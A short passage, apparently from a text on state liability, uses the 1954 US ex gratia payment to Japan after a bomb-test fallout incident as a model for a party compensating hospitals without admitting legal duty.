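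A might still pay to repair its relations with C. After fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, the United States gave Japan $2 million and said it was paying without regard to legal liability. A could offer the hospitals money on the same terms. The money would arrive much sooner than a court award, but it would not help the next claimant prove that a duty exists.
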